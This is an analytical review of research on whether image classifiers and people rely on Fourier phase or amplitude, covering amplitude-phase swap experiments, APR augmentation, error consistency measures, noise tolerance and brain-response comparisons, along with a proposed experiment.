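When image classifiers recognise anything in the combined picture, it is usually the image that supplied the phases. They fail to recognise either image more often than people do. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, reported networks that followed the amplitudes instead, but their evidence was a few selected examples. An earlier test on unselected photographs found that this rarely happens.

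An amplitude-phase swap combines the amplitude of one image with the phase of another. The two cues then suggest different answers, so the model's answer can show which cue it followed. Phase noise and low contrast instead degrade a single image, so they measure how much damage a model tolerates.

### An uneven contest

Suppose a picture combines the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. A model that answers "revolver" has followed phase, and one that answers "jigsaw puzzle" has followed amplitude. A model can also give an answer that fits neither image, such as "doormat".

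The two donors don't start out equal. If A₁ and A₂ are the amplitudes of the two pictures, the correlation between the mixture and the phase donor is

r = Σ A₁A₂ / √(ΣA₁² · ΣA₂²)

where the sums run over all gratings except the average brightness. Suppose the amplitudes of both pictures scatter independently around the same 1/f curve, as they do in random textures. Then r is about π/4, or 0.79. The correlation with the amplitude donor averages zero, because the mixture has none of that donor's phases. A swap therefore leaves about as much of the phase donor as phase noise of ±67° would, while the amplitude donor keeps only its spectrum.

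Any model that compares images point by point will follow the phase donor. A model can follow the amplitude donor only if it responds to the balance of frequencies and orientations across the whole image and that balance is distinctive enough to suggest a particular object.

### The revolver and the jigsaw puzzle

The revolver mixture is Chen's best-known example. A convolutional network labelled it "jigsaw puzzle", although people can still see the revolver. Chen and colleagues also swapped amplitudes within four pairs of small pictures. Some came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and others from a set of house numbers unlike anything the network had learned. In each pair, the network's labels followed the amplitudes. The researchers concluded that ordinary convolutional networks tend to pick up amplitude rather than phase.

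These examples prove that a network can follow amplitude, but not that it usually does, because the researchers did not report how often it happened across a test set. A few thousand photographs can form millions of pairs, so a network that followed amplitude only 1% of the time would still produce many such examples. A jigsaw puzzle may also be an unusually good amplitude donor. Its interlocking pieces repeat at regular intervals, which concentrates its amplitude in certain gratings, and even people identify perfectly regular patterns by their amplitude spectrum after a swap.

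Later papers have described the finding with varying confidence. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera took the revolver example to mean that amplitude generally determines a network's predictions (*Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, 2022). They later wrote that networks "sometimes" rely on amplitude (*Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, 2023), which is closer to what the example supports.

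Chen's group offered further evidence from networks trained on pictures in which they had replaced the amplitudes or phases of some frequencies with a constant. Accuracy varied more when they changed the amplitudes than when they changed the phases. But because each network learned from altered pictures, the experiment measures what a network can learn when part of the spectrum is missing, not whether an ordinary network uses amplitude or phase when it has both.

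The other argument is that common kinds of image damage change the high-frequency amplitudes but hardly affect phase, so a network that fails on damaged pictures must depend on amplitude. This is wrong for random noise, one of the main kinds of damage they tested. Suppose noise adds a weak wave of amplitude n to a grating of amplitude A, and θ is the difference between their phases. The result is approximately

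new amplitude ≈ A · [1 + (n/A) cos θ]

new phase ≈ φ + (n/A) sin θ

Averaged over all values of θ, the relative change in amplitude is the same size as the change in phase in radians. At high frequencies, where photographs have little power, the noise can be stronger than the picture's waves and make their phases almost random. A network's failure on noisy pictures is therefore as compatible with dependence on phase as with dependence on amplitude.

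### What happens with unselected pairs

Three years before Chen's paper, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the phase of one photograph with the amplitude of another, without selecting striking examples (*Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, 2018). They used 180 ImageNet photographs from different categories. The networks received mixtures of all possible pairs. For the human test, the researchers divided the photographs into 90 pairs so that nobody saw the same photograph twice. Three hundred people each saw 30 mixtures, for 100 milliseconds each, and typed what they had seen, or "none".

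| Viewer | Phase donor | Neither | Amplitude donor or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.7% | 45.0% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 36.3% | 59.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet | 42.1% | 53.6% | 3.5% |

When VGG-19 recognised either picture, it recognised the phase donor at least 90% of the time. The last column is only slightly above the 2.0% expected by chance, and it includes mixtures in which the network recognised both pictures. So these networks rarely followed amplitude, but changing the amplitudes often stopped them from recognising the phase donor, which happened less often with people.

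Gruber and colleagues scored the networks leniently, counting a donor as recognised if any of a network's top five labels for the mixture was also among its top five for that donor's original photograph. With two labels instead of five, the networks recognised even fewer mixtures. People had to name something without a list of options, although any part of the scene counted as correct. The difference of 13 to 18 percentage points between people and networks therefore depends partly on the scoring rules, but the rules can hardly explain why recognition so consistently favoured the phase donor.

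This doesn't rule out Chen's claim for small images. CIFAR-10 networks get far less detail than ImageNet networks and have only ten possible labels, so a weak amplitude cue might determine the prediction more often. Counting all three outcomes on the CIFAR-10 test set would show whether the claim holds there.

### Training a network to follow phase

Chen's group also used swaps as training material, in a method called amplitude-phase recombination (APR). It has two versions:

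- APR-P takes two training pictures, combines the phases of one with the amplitudes of the other, and gives the mixture the label of the phase donor. Because the amplitudes come from a random picture, they are useless for predicting the label.
- APR-S makes two altered copies of the same picture, for example by rotating one and shearing the other, and combines the phases of one copy with the amplitudes of the other. The label stays the same.

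The researchers tested both versions of APR on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels each. A network's score is its errors on each kind of damage divided by those of AlexNet, an older network, then averaged across the 15 kinds, so lower is better. Using both versions reduced a ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 65.0, while its errors on undamaged pictures rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%.

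The later *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) lists a smaller improvement for the combined method, with an error of 68.9. The difference comes mainly from higher errors on noisy pictures. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture without separating phase from amplitude, has a similar error of 68.4. The paper's own method, which swaps the amplitudes of coarse structure and also exchanges fine detail between pictures, reached 67.3. It also lowered the error of a small vision transformer from 59.5 to 54.8.

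Much of the improvement may come from training on more varied pictures, so it doesn't show that dependence on amplitude was the original problem. In APR-S, phase and amplitude come from the same picture and indicate the same label, yet APR-S alone scored 70.5, almost as good as APR-P's 69.3. On CIFAR-10 it did much better than APR-P, with an average error on damaged pictures of 12.2% compared with 19.7%.

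The results for individual kinds of damage fit the idea better. Lowering the contrast changes only the amplitudes, so a network used to random amplitudes should cope well with it. APR-P improved the low-contrast score from 79 to 58, while APR-S improved it only to 70. Neither version improved the score for zoom blur, which smears a picture outwards from its centre and so also disturbs the phases.

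Chen and colleagues also added the swaps to adversarial training. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Adding the swaps raised accuracy under attack from 43.2% to 45.7% and accuracy on clean pictures from 83.3% to 84.3%. *DAT* (2024), by other researchers, mixes specially designed amplitudes into training pictures and reports a similar gain of about 2 percentage points on three sets of small pictures.

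Swaps without adversarial training gave almost no protection against attacks. In 2022 experiments by Tan and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with APR got 0.3% right under a strong attack, compared with 0.0% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Combining APR with adversarial training gave worse results than their other baselines, so even the small gain may depend on the details of training.

### Which cue is easier to learn?

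Tan and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on swapped pictures, then tested them on intact ones. A ResNet-50 trained to label each swapped picture by the image that supplied its phase got 92.7% of the intact pictures right, close to the 94.1% of a network trained on ordinary pictures. One trained to label by the image that supplied the amplitude reached 51.7%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so amplitude carries useful information about these pictures, as it does for scene classifiers that sort photographs by their spectra.

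A third network received both labels for each mixture, so it could have learned from either. It scored 92.3%, almost the same as the network trained on phase labels alone. So training that rewarded phase and amplitude equally produced a network that could recognise objects from their phases, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for amplitude.

Networks may nevertheless rely on amplitude first. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They periodically tested it on ordinary patches and on patches that combined the amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other, counting an answer as correct if it matched the amplitudes. At first the network did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped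 patches than on the ordinary ones, because it had begun to use phase.

Their explanation is that amplitude is statistically simpler. If a type of picture has the same statistics everywhere, as a uniform fabric does, its amplitudes determine how strongly any two pixels are correlated. Phase affects only relations among larger groups of pixels, and in their mathematical model the first useful relation involves four. Ricci and colleagues proved that if all gratings have the same average amplitude, a single artificial neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to find such a signal, where N is the number of pixels. For a 16-by-16-pixel patch, N³ is about 17 million.

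Real networks learn phase much faster than that, apparently because natural amplitudes are not equal. The 1/f spectrum makes a few coarse gratings much stronger than the rest, which gives the network fewer directions to search. The researchers tested this with a ResNet-18 and ten broad ImageNet classes. The network began to learn later when they set all amplitudes to the same value, and learned faster when they gave every picture the training set's average amplitudes. In both cases only the phases could distinguish the classes, so amplitudes can help a network learn to use phase even when they contain no information about the class. Ricci and colleagues support this effect mathematically but do not fully prove it.

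A model's answer to an image that combines one picture's phase with another's amplitude may therefore depend on how long the model has trained. Training time can't explain the revolver result unless Chen's group used an unusually undertrained network, but it is a reason to expect better models to follow phase more.

### More than 150 models

In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) found that models that were more accurate on ordinary pictures followed phase more often. They combined phase and amplitude from different pictures, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and measured how often each of more than 150 models gave the result the label of the picture that supplied its phase. Transformers generally did so more often than convolutional networks. The best model reached only about half of human performance.

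The comparison with people is hard to interpret because the short conference abstract describes no human experiment. In Gruber's test, people followed phase 54.7% of the time. Half of that would be about 27%, which is lower than VGG-19's result under Gruber's generous scoring. If Garity's group instead assumed that people are nearly always right, half would be almost 50%, and the best model would be close to Gruber's human observers. Viewing time would matter too, since 100 milliseconds gives people very little time to study a confusing picture.

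The trend across models also has two possible explanations. Better models may have shifted from amplitude to phase, as Garity and colleagues suggest. Or they may be better at recognising damaged pictures, and so identify the phase donor in mixtures where an older model recognised neither donor. Gruber's results make the second explanation plausible, because the older networks already rarely followed amplitude, which left little room for a shift to phase. Counting the answers that matched the amplitude donor would show how much each explanation contributes.

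Phase-following also rose with shape bias. Researchers usually measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Wolff and colleagues give the human value as 0.96.

The correlation fits the idea that phase carries shape and amplitude carries texture, but the two tests don't separate the same cues. The edges of the wrinkles in elephant skin, for example, depend on phase as much as the elephant's outline does. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that the shape and texture cues each contain some of the other. Across many models, how accurately a model named the supposed texture was related to how well it recognised pure shapes.

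Their objection to the ratio applies equally to swaps. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. A phase bias calculated only from recognised mixtures would be 1 for people and at least 0.90 for VGG-19, although VGG-19 recognised the phase donor in a third fewer mixtures than people did.

### Swapping inside the network

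Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, applied the swap to a network's internal features, the numbers that one layer computes from a picture and passes to the next, instead of to the pictures themselves. Yıldırım ran two pictures of different classes through a network, stopped at a chosen layer, and combined the sizes of one picture's features with the signs of the other's. For example, the sizes from (3, −1, 2) and the signs from (−5, −4, 1) give (−3, −1, 2). The network then computed a label from the mixed features.

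The experiment tested four networks on 2,488 pairs of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are standard designs. GFNet filters its features with a Fourier transform, and PRISM2D, which Yıldırım adapted for the experiment, uses complex numbers as features. A complex number has an angle instead of a sign, so the swap exchanged angles in PRISM2D.

| Network | Accuracy on intact pictures | Follows the sign or angle donor at the last block |
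|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | about 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | 88% |
| PRISM2D | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet | about 78% | 75% |

When phase and amplitude came from different images, each network identified the one that supplied the sign or phase angle almost as often as it correctly identified an intact image. ViT followed the sign from its first block, PRISM2D and GFNet came to follow it over their early and middle layers, and ResNet-50 did so only in its last few blocks.

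ResNet-50 at first seemed not to follow signs. Each of its blocks ends by setting negative features to zero, which leaves no signs to swap. Yıldırım therefore swapped the signs just before that step, where they determine which features become zero. Swapping them there transfers the other image's entire pattern of active and inactive features.

Yıldırım found that the sizes still differed between pictures in the last layers, with a correlation of about 0.6. Had they been nearly the same, a mixture would have been almost identical to the picture that supplied its signs, and following that picture would have been trivial. Replacing each picture's sizes with an average hardly changed accuracy, except in ResNet-50, where accuracy fell almost to chance. Randomising the phases instead reduced accuracy to about 2%. Yıldırım also kept the sizes from picture A but took the phases from a third picture,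 C, instead of B. At one late layer, PRISM2D then answered with C's class 84.3% of the time and B's 2.7%.

These controls show that signs and angles determine the answer, but they have an advantage from simple arithmetic alone. If two unrelated lists of random numbers come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, combining the sizes from one with the signs from the other gives a list that has a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, with the list that supplied the signs and zero with the list that supplied the sizes. Yıldırım acknowledges that this kind of similarity is built into the method and relies on the changed predictions instead. But a final layer that takes a weighted sum of its features will usually follow the more similar list, so the predictions partly reflect the same arithmetic.

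### Why the internal result doesn't contradict Chen

A model that uses only an image's amplitude spectrum can still follow the signs of features perfectly, because a feature's sign is not the phase of a grating in the image. For example, a program could have a single feature, the strength of an image's vertical stripes minus the strength of its horizontal ones, and answer "tall building" if the result is positive and "coast" if it is negative. A coast might score −3 and a tall building +2.

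If we swap inside the program, combining the size of the coast's feature value with the sign of the building's, the result is +3, so the program outputs "tall building" and follows the image that supplied the sign. If we instead swap the pictures, combining the coast's amplitudes with the building's phases, the feature is still −3, so the program outputs "coast" and follows amplitude. The same program would support Yıldırım's conclusion in the first test and Chen's in the second.

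In Yıldırım's experiment, "phase" refers to several things, including signs, the angles of complex features, and the Fourier phase of a map of features across the picture. The last is closest to the original swap because it concerns where features occur. Swapping it near ResNet-50's second block moved about 70% of predictions to the image that supplied the phase, but the effect faded in later layers as the network condensed its maps into averages that no longer record position. Yıldırım calls the link between signs and visible shape only a loose analogy. Baker's experiment with animal silhouettes adds another meaning, the phase of an outline.

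For comparison, Yıldırım also did the usual swap of amplitude and phase in the pixels. In PRISM2D and GFNet, which had the same training and similar accuracy, only about 14% of predictions followed the phase donor. Guessing would give 1%, so both networks still used some phase information, but their predictions followed the phase donor far less often than in the internal swap. The 14% is also well below the 36–42% in Gruber's test, which counted a match among five labels, while Yıldırım counted only the top label.

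In Gruber's test, most of the mixtures that weren't classified as the phase donor matched neither picture. The same may be true here, so the 14% doesn't imply that the other 86% followed amplitude. PRISM2D and GFNet are also small networks trained on about 127,000 pictures, far fewer than CLIP was. The 2026 swap experiments by Ricci and Yıldırım did not include any large image-text model, so they don't show whether the models that now match people on phase noise also match them on swaps.

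## Does a human-like score mean that a model uses human-like cues?

A human-like score is only weak evidence that a model uses human-like cues. A model may cope with phase noise because it has learned to ignore noise in general. It may also be as accurate as people but fail on different pictures, or give different wrong answers to the same ones. Even a score based on comparing errors picture by picture can rise a lot when researchers just blur the pictures before giving them to the model.

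### Passing by ignoring noise

A model's accuracy at naming objects in pictures with phase noise depends on both how well it tolerates the added noise and how well it recognises what is left of the original. Phase noise fades every grating by the same fraction, so it weakens both an animal's outline and the pattern of its fur. A model that relied entirely on fur could score as well as one that relied on outlines if it tolerated the noise better.

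Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured how much training can change this tolerance. Twenty people and eight standard convolutional networks sorted 800 greyscale pictures into 16 categories. The researchers mixed the pictures with two kinds of noise. In pixel noise, every pixel has its own random brightness. Phase-scrambled noise is a cloudy texture, which they made by giving random phases to the average amplitude spectrum of all 800 pictures. They avoided using each picture's own spectrum because it might have given away the category. For a picture with weight w,

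mixed image = w · picture + (1 − w) · noise

The table gives the weight at which accuracy reached 50%, so lower numbers mean greater tolerance.

| Viewer | Pixel noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks (average) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People tolerated both phase-scrambled noise and pixel noise better than the networks did. Phase-scrambled noise was harder for people, while pixel noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. If the picture and noise had equal contrast, the two weights for phase-scrambled noise would correspond to phase noise of about ±119° for people and ±91° for the networks.

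Jang's group then trained one of the networks, VGG-19, on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures. After this training, it outperformed all 20 people with both kinds of noise. The training also changed which kind was harder for the network. Like the people, it now did worse with phase-scrambled noise.

The new order has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on which cues the network uses. Pixel noise varies independently at each pixel, so averaging over a small area cancels much of it. Phase-scrambled noise varies as gradually as the picture does, so the same averaging can't separate it from the picture. In the trained network, the effect of pixel noise shrank from layer to layer, while the effect of phase-scrambled noise stayed almost constant. Any system that learns to average over space should tolerate pixel noise better than phase-scrambled noise, whether it recognizes objects by outline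 or by texture.

Training also brought the network closer to people on individual pictures, which is better evidence of similar processing. In a second experiment, 20 people watched each picture emerge slowly from pixel noise and pressed a key when they recognised it. The picture's weight at that moment correlated at 0.24 with the weight VGG-19 needed without noise training, and at 0.53 with the weight it needed after training. People also marked the parts of each picture that had helped them, and in heavy noise only the trained network relied on similar parts.

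A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in people's thresholds. Some agreement would arise between any two noise-tolerant viewers, because a large, high-contrast object is easier for everyone. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, but that figure compares averages over ten people, so two individuals would agree less. The second experiment used only pixel noise, so we don't know whether the trained network would match people picture by picture with phase noise.

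### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It compares how often two viewers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency is measured with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. For two viewers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ whose errors are unrelated, that expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts. Kappa also counts agreement on correct answers, but the paper defends the name "error consistency" because highly accurate viewers agree on most pictures anyway, so their few errors are the most informative trials.

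Suppose a person and a model each name 75 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and κ depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.33 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 80% | 0.47 |
| 25 | 100% | 1 |

Raw agreement can be misleading when accuracy is high. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two viewers who are each 95% accurate. Even if the two viewers never err on the same picture, they agree on 90% of pictures, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance.

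*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive interpretation of κ. If the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and responds independently on the rest, and both have the same accuracy, then κ equals the share it copies. A κ of 0.47 is what we would see if the model copied 47 of the 100 results.

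κ can be well above zero without any shared cue. Suppose two viewers are both 95% accurate on the easy half of the pictures and 55% accurate on the hard half, and their errors are unrelated within each half. Their overall accuracy is 75%, but they agree on 70.5% of the pictures, so κ is 0.21. The average κ between two people in the 2021 benchmark was 0.43, so differences in difficulty shared by all viewers could produce about half of that value.

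### More accurate models, different errors

Geirhos's group found that on five of the 17 sets of altered pictures in the 2021 benchmark, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models also shared more errors with people. On the other twelve, which included phase noise, low contrast and power equalisation, greater accuracy did not come with more shared errors. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models overall but had poor error consistency with people. CLIP, which was less accurate, had the highest error consistency of any model.

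Most of the models made similar errors, despite differing in design and training method. The researchers suspect that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to predict the label in those pictures. They found support for this in two very different networks trained on the same pictures, which shared more errors than two identical networks trained on different pictures. A model may therefore tolerate phase noise because it uses regularities in its training pictures that people never use.

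Part of the gap between people and accurate models arises because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person is 75% accurate and a model is 95% accurate. Even if the person misses every picture that the model misses, the two agree on only 80% of pictures. Chance alone would give 72.5% agreement, so κ can't exceed 0.27. Klein's group points out that people's accuracies are closer to one another than to those of models, so we should expect κ to be higher between two people than between a person and a model.

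Error consistency is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues calculated that, for a true value of 0.5, even 400 pictures leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. When they resampled the benchmark data, people still agreed more with one another than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Resampling accounts for chance variation but not for mismatched accuracy, so it can't show how much of the human–model gap comes from different cues.

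Xu and colleagues found that error consistency between people dropped sharply once phase noise made the pictures very difficult, but stayed high at low contrast, even at 5%. It may stay high because lowering the contrast hides the same pictures from everyone, namely those in which the object was already faint. Xu's group thinks that people's errors become more individual as recognition gets harder, so under strong phase noise there is less of a common human pattern for a model to match.

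The ranking of models also depended on difficulty. Convolutional networks shared more errors with people than vision transformers did under moderate distortions, but fewer under severe ones. Image-text models such as CLIP did comparatively well in both cases. Averaging over all levels of a distortion can hide such a reversal.

### Which wrong answer?

Two viewers who both fail to recognise a dog count as agreeing even if one answers "bear" and the other "chair". Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two viewers chose the same wrong category. At very low contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognise but hardly at all on what to call the others. *More Accurate, Less Human: Gestalt Grouping in Vision Models* (2026) compares models' answers with the most common human answer to each silhouette, whether or not that answer is correct. On this task, more accurate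 models did not necessarily agree more with people.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked at the direction of mistakes. If a viewer calls 10% of dogs "bear" but only 4% of bears "dog", the confusion has a direction, with a difference of 6 percentage points. They calculated this difference for all 120 pairs of the 16 categories, using the human and network answers from the 2018 experiments with twelve distortions.

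In 71% of the pairs, people mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse, with an average difference of about 4 percentage points. The networks did so in only 54% of the pairs, but the average difference was about 14 points. People's confusions were therefore often lopsided, but only slightly, while the networks concentrated their errors in a few categories. The categories that attracted errors changed with the distortion more often for networks than for people.

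Training on distortions did not give the networks a human-like pattern of confusions. Networks trained on one distortion or on a mixture of noise types had average differences of 3 points or less, below the human level, but still had directional confusions in only 50–58% of pairs. The newer models that the 2021 benchmark ranks as most human-like by error consistency (κ), including CLIP, had directional confusions in 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people on the same data. A high κ therefore doesn't guarantee a human-like pattern of confusions.

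However, the percentage of pairs is a fragile measure. Caglar and colleagues count almost any difference as a direction, so a single stray answer can add a pair, and a viewer who makes few errors will have fewer pairs. They found that individual people also had fewer directional pairs than the pooled group, apparently because each person contributed fewer trials. A second measure, which corrects for the number of errors, is how much more often a viewer's errors are the most common wrong answer than they would be if the errors were scattered. The difference was 28 percentage points for networks and 9 for people.

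This concentration is good evidence that networks decide differently from people, but it doesn't show which cue they use. A network could extract the same outline as a person and still answer "dog" whenever the outline was unclear, because a constant in its last layer favours that answer. The analysis also combines twelve distortions, so it can't show how much of the difference arises with phase noise.

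### Raising the score with a blur

In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues raised the error consistency between a large version of CLIP and people from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining the model. They only blurred the benchmark pictures before showing them to the model. The people had seen the pictures unblurred.

Wolff's group wanted to explain an earlier result about Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text. Researchers can also use Imagen as a classifier by testing which label best accounts for a picture. In 2023, Jaini and colleagues found that it had the most human-like errors and shape bias of any model up to then. They suggested that learning to generate pictures might be the cause, which would have supported the theory that human vision also works partly by generating what it expects to see. But Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail,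 so Wolff's group gave the CLIP model pictures shrunk to the same size and enlarged again.

| Viewer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP model, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP model, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

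Shrinking the pictures was enough to raise CLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and bring its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. This removes the main reason for crediting generative training with Imagen's scores, though it doesn't prove that the training contributes nothing, because the researchers did not test Imagen on full-size pictures. Someone who saw only the scores might have drawn a conclusion about how the brain works from the effect of shrinking the input.

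Some of the increase probably comes from matching human accuracy. Blurring reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. With people at 72%, the highest possible error consistency (κ) is about 0.84 for a model at 78% and 1 for a model at 72%. If κ had stayed at the same fraction of its maximum, it would have risen from 0.28 to 0.33, about half of the observed increase. This estimate is rough because the maximum differs for each level of each distortion. Wolff and colleagues also observed that CLIP-family models tended to reach their highest error consistency when their accuracy was close to human accuracy.

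They argue that the likeness is real because blurring gives the model something closer to the picture that reaches a person's visual cortex. The eye's optics and the early stages of vision also weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blur that worked best, 2.5 pixels, roughly reproduces people's sensitivity to each spatial frequency at 200 milliseconds, the viewing time in the benchmark. Using an estimate of human contrast sensitivity directly as the filter gave practically the same error consistency, 0.365.

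This is plausible because the best blur agrees with an independent measurement of human vision. An algorithm that searched for the best filter, without being designed to favour a blur, also found one that kept mainly low frequencies. The filter's score of 0.38 may be slightly too high because the search used the same pictures and human answers as the final test.

Wolff and colleagues' explanation predicts that the best amount of blur would be smaller if people had more time to look, because human vision then becomes more sensitive to fine detail. They did not test this because people would make too few errors to compare. Even if they are right, the likeness is in which frequencies reach the model, and the model could still use them differently from people. For example, a blurred zebra has a coarse outline and coarse stripes, and a viewer could rely on either.

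A model can exceed the error consistency of 0.43 found between people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the ideal set of answers would have an average error consistency of 0.674 with the benchmark's human observers. A model giving those answers would match what most people got right or wrong on each picture, without any one person's peculiar errors. A model that reached 0.43 would therefore share as many errors with people as a typical person does, but it could still miss much of what people have in common.

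### A test with four versions of each picture

A single phase-noise score combines tolerance of low contrast, tolerance of noise and any special sensitivity to phase. The following test, which is a proposal and not a published experiment, would separate them. People and models would see four versions of each photograph, three of which keep the same 41% of the original signal.

| Version | Signal left | Added noise, relative to original RMS contrast | Total RMS contrast |
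|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | none | 100% |
| Faded | 41% | none | 41% |
| Faded, with independent noise | 41% | 91% | 100% |
| Phase noise of ±120° | 41% | 91% | 100% |

To make the independent noise, the experimenter would randomise all the phases of the same photograph, scale the resulting texture to 91% and add it to the faded picture. This would restore the original contrast.

The drop in accuracy from the intact to the faded version would show how much low contrast reduces a viewer's accuracy. People should lose very little accuracy at 41% contrast. A model that loses much more is unusually sensitive to low contrast, which could also lower its accuracy in other tests.

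Adding independent noise to the faded picture would then show the effect of masking, because the signal is the same in both versions and any further loss comes from the noise. On this test, a model could resemble people simply because it had trained on noisy pictures.

Comparing independent noise with phase noise is the most informative step. Both versions have the same expected signal, noise power and average spectrum, so general noise tolerance should help about equally with both. But with phase noise of ±120°, about 73% of the noise power is in waves shifted a quarter of a cycle from the picture's own, compared with 50% for independent noise. At an edge, where many waves cross zero together, this larger share makes the steepness vary about a quarter less around its average, but makes false bright and dark lines about 20% stronger. A viewer who looks for steps in brightness might therefore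 do slightly better with phase noise, while one misled by false lines might do worse.

Wichmann's account of disrupted edges implies that people do worse with phase noise than with independent noise. If they do, a model that shows no such difference is missing something about human vision, even if its overall accuracy with phase noise matches theirs.

If people did equally well with both versions of each picture, a human-like score on phase noise would mean only that a model tolerates noise as people do. Matching people on this comparison would then also mean little, because even a program that compares each picture with stored examples should do about equally well with both versions.

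Another control would be to train a copy of the model on pictures with independent noise, then test it with phase noise. If training raised its accuracy on phase noise as much as on independent noise, noise tolerance would be enough to explain a good phase-noise score. Jang's networks learned from a similar mixture of pictures and scrambled texture, but the researchers did not test them on pictures whose own phases were disturbed.

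The details matter because the expected difference between the two noisy versions is small:

- The contrast of every photograph should be halved first to avoid clipping.
- The experimenter should measure the surviving signal in each phase-noise picture and keep only those close to 0.41.
- No person should see the same photograph in more than one version.
- Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per viewer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. At ±120°, people score only about 39% with 16 categories but at least 75% when choosing between two pictures, so a task with a few categories would probably suit the noisy versions best.

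People would be close to perfect on the intact and faded versions of such an easy task, so error consistency would be useful only for the two noisy versions. For the others, the measure would have to be accuracy or the lowest contrast at which people still succeed.

A model could match people's accuracy on all four versions and still rely on different features. To test for this, the experimenter could apply the same four treatments to pictures in which outline and texture indicate different categories. If the model switched from classifying by outline to classifying by texture as noise increased, and people did not, they would differ in a way that accuracy on ordinary photographs would not show.

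### Comparing models with brain responses

Researchers can also compare a model's internal responses with brain activity, which doesn't depend on anyone naming the picture. Jang and colleagues used fMRI to record eight people's brain activity while they looked at objects in noise. A classifier identified the objects from activity in early visual cortex less accurately with phase-scrambled noise than with pixel noise, as expected from people's behaviour. From its fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the similarities between brain responses better than a network without noise training. Noise training may have improved this match mainly by removing the effect of the noise.

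*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) includes brain responses to changes in both contrast and phase, so the two effects can be compared. Eight people viewed 284 artificial or altered images in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. These included four scenes (a forest, a superhighway, a boulevard and office cubicles) at 100%, 50%, 10%, 6% and 4% contrast. The researchers also took the 50%-contrast versions and blended their phases with random ones, at 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% coherence. The effect of phase should therefore be measured against the original 50%-contrast versions.

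Activity in early visual areas rose strongly with contrast. The parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to places, was more active for ordinary scenes than for scenes with low contrast or low phase coherence. Images with low coherence activated the early areas more than the higher ones. In a model of human vision, early layers should likewise respond to contrast even when the phases are random, while the responses of later layers should also depend on the phases forming a scene.

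The researchers used the internal features of several networks to predict the brain responses. They fitted the predictions to the same people's responses to natural photographs, then applied them to the artificial images. AlexNet and a vision transformer differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance on natural photographs, but by up to 25 points on the artificial images, where the transformer did better. Unfamiliar images can therefore expose differences between networks that are hard to see with ordinary photographs. The results for artificial images cover all 284 of them, most of which were words, gratings or coloured noise, so they don't show which network handles phase best.

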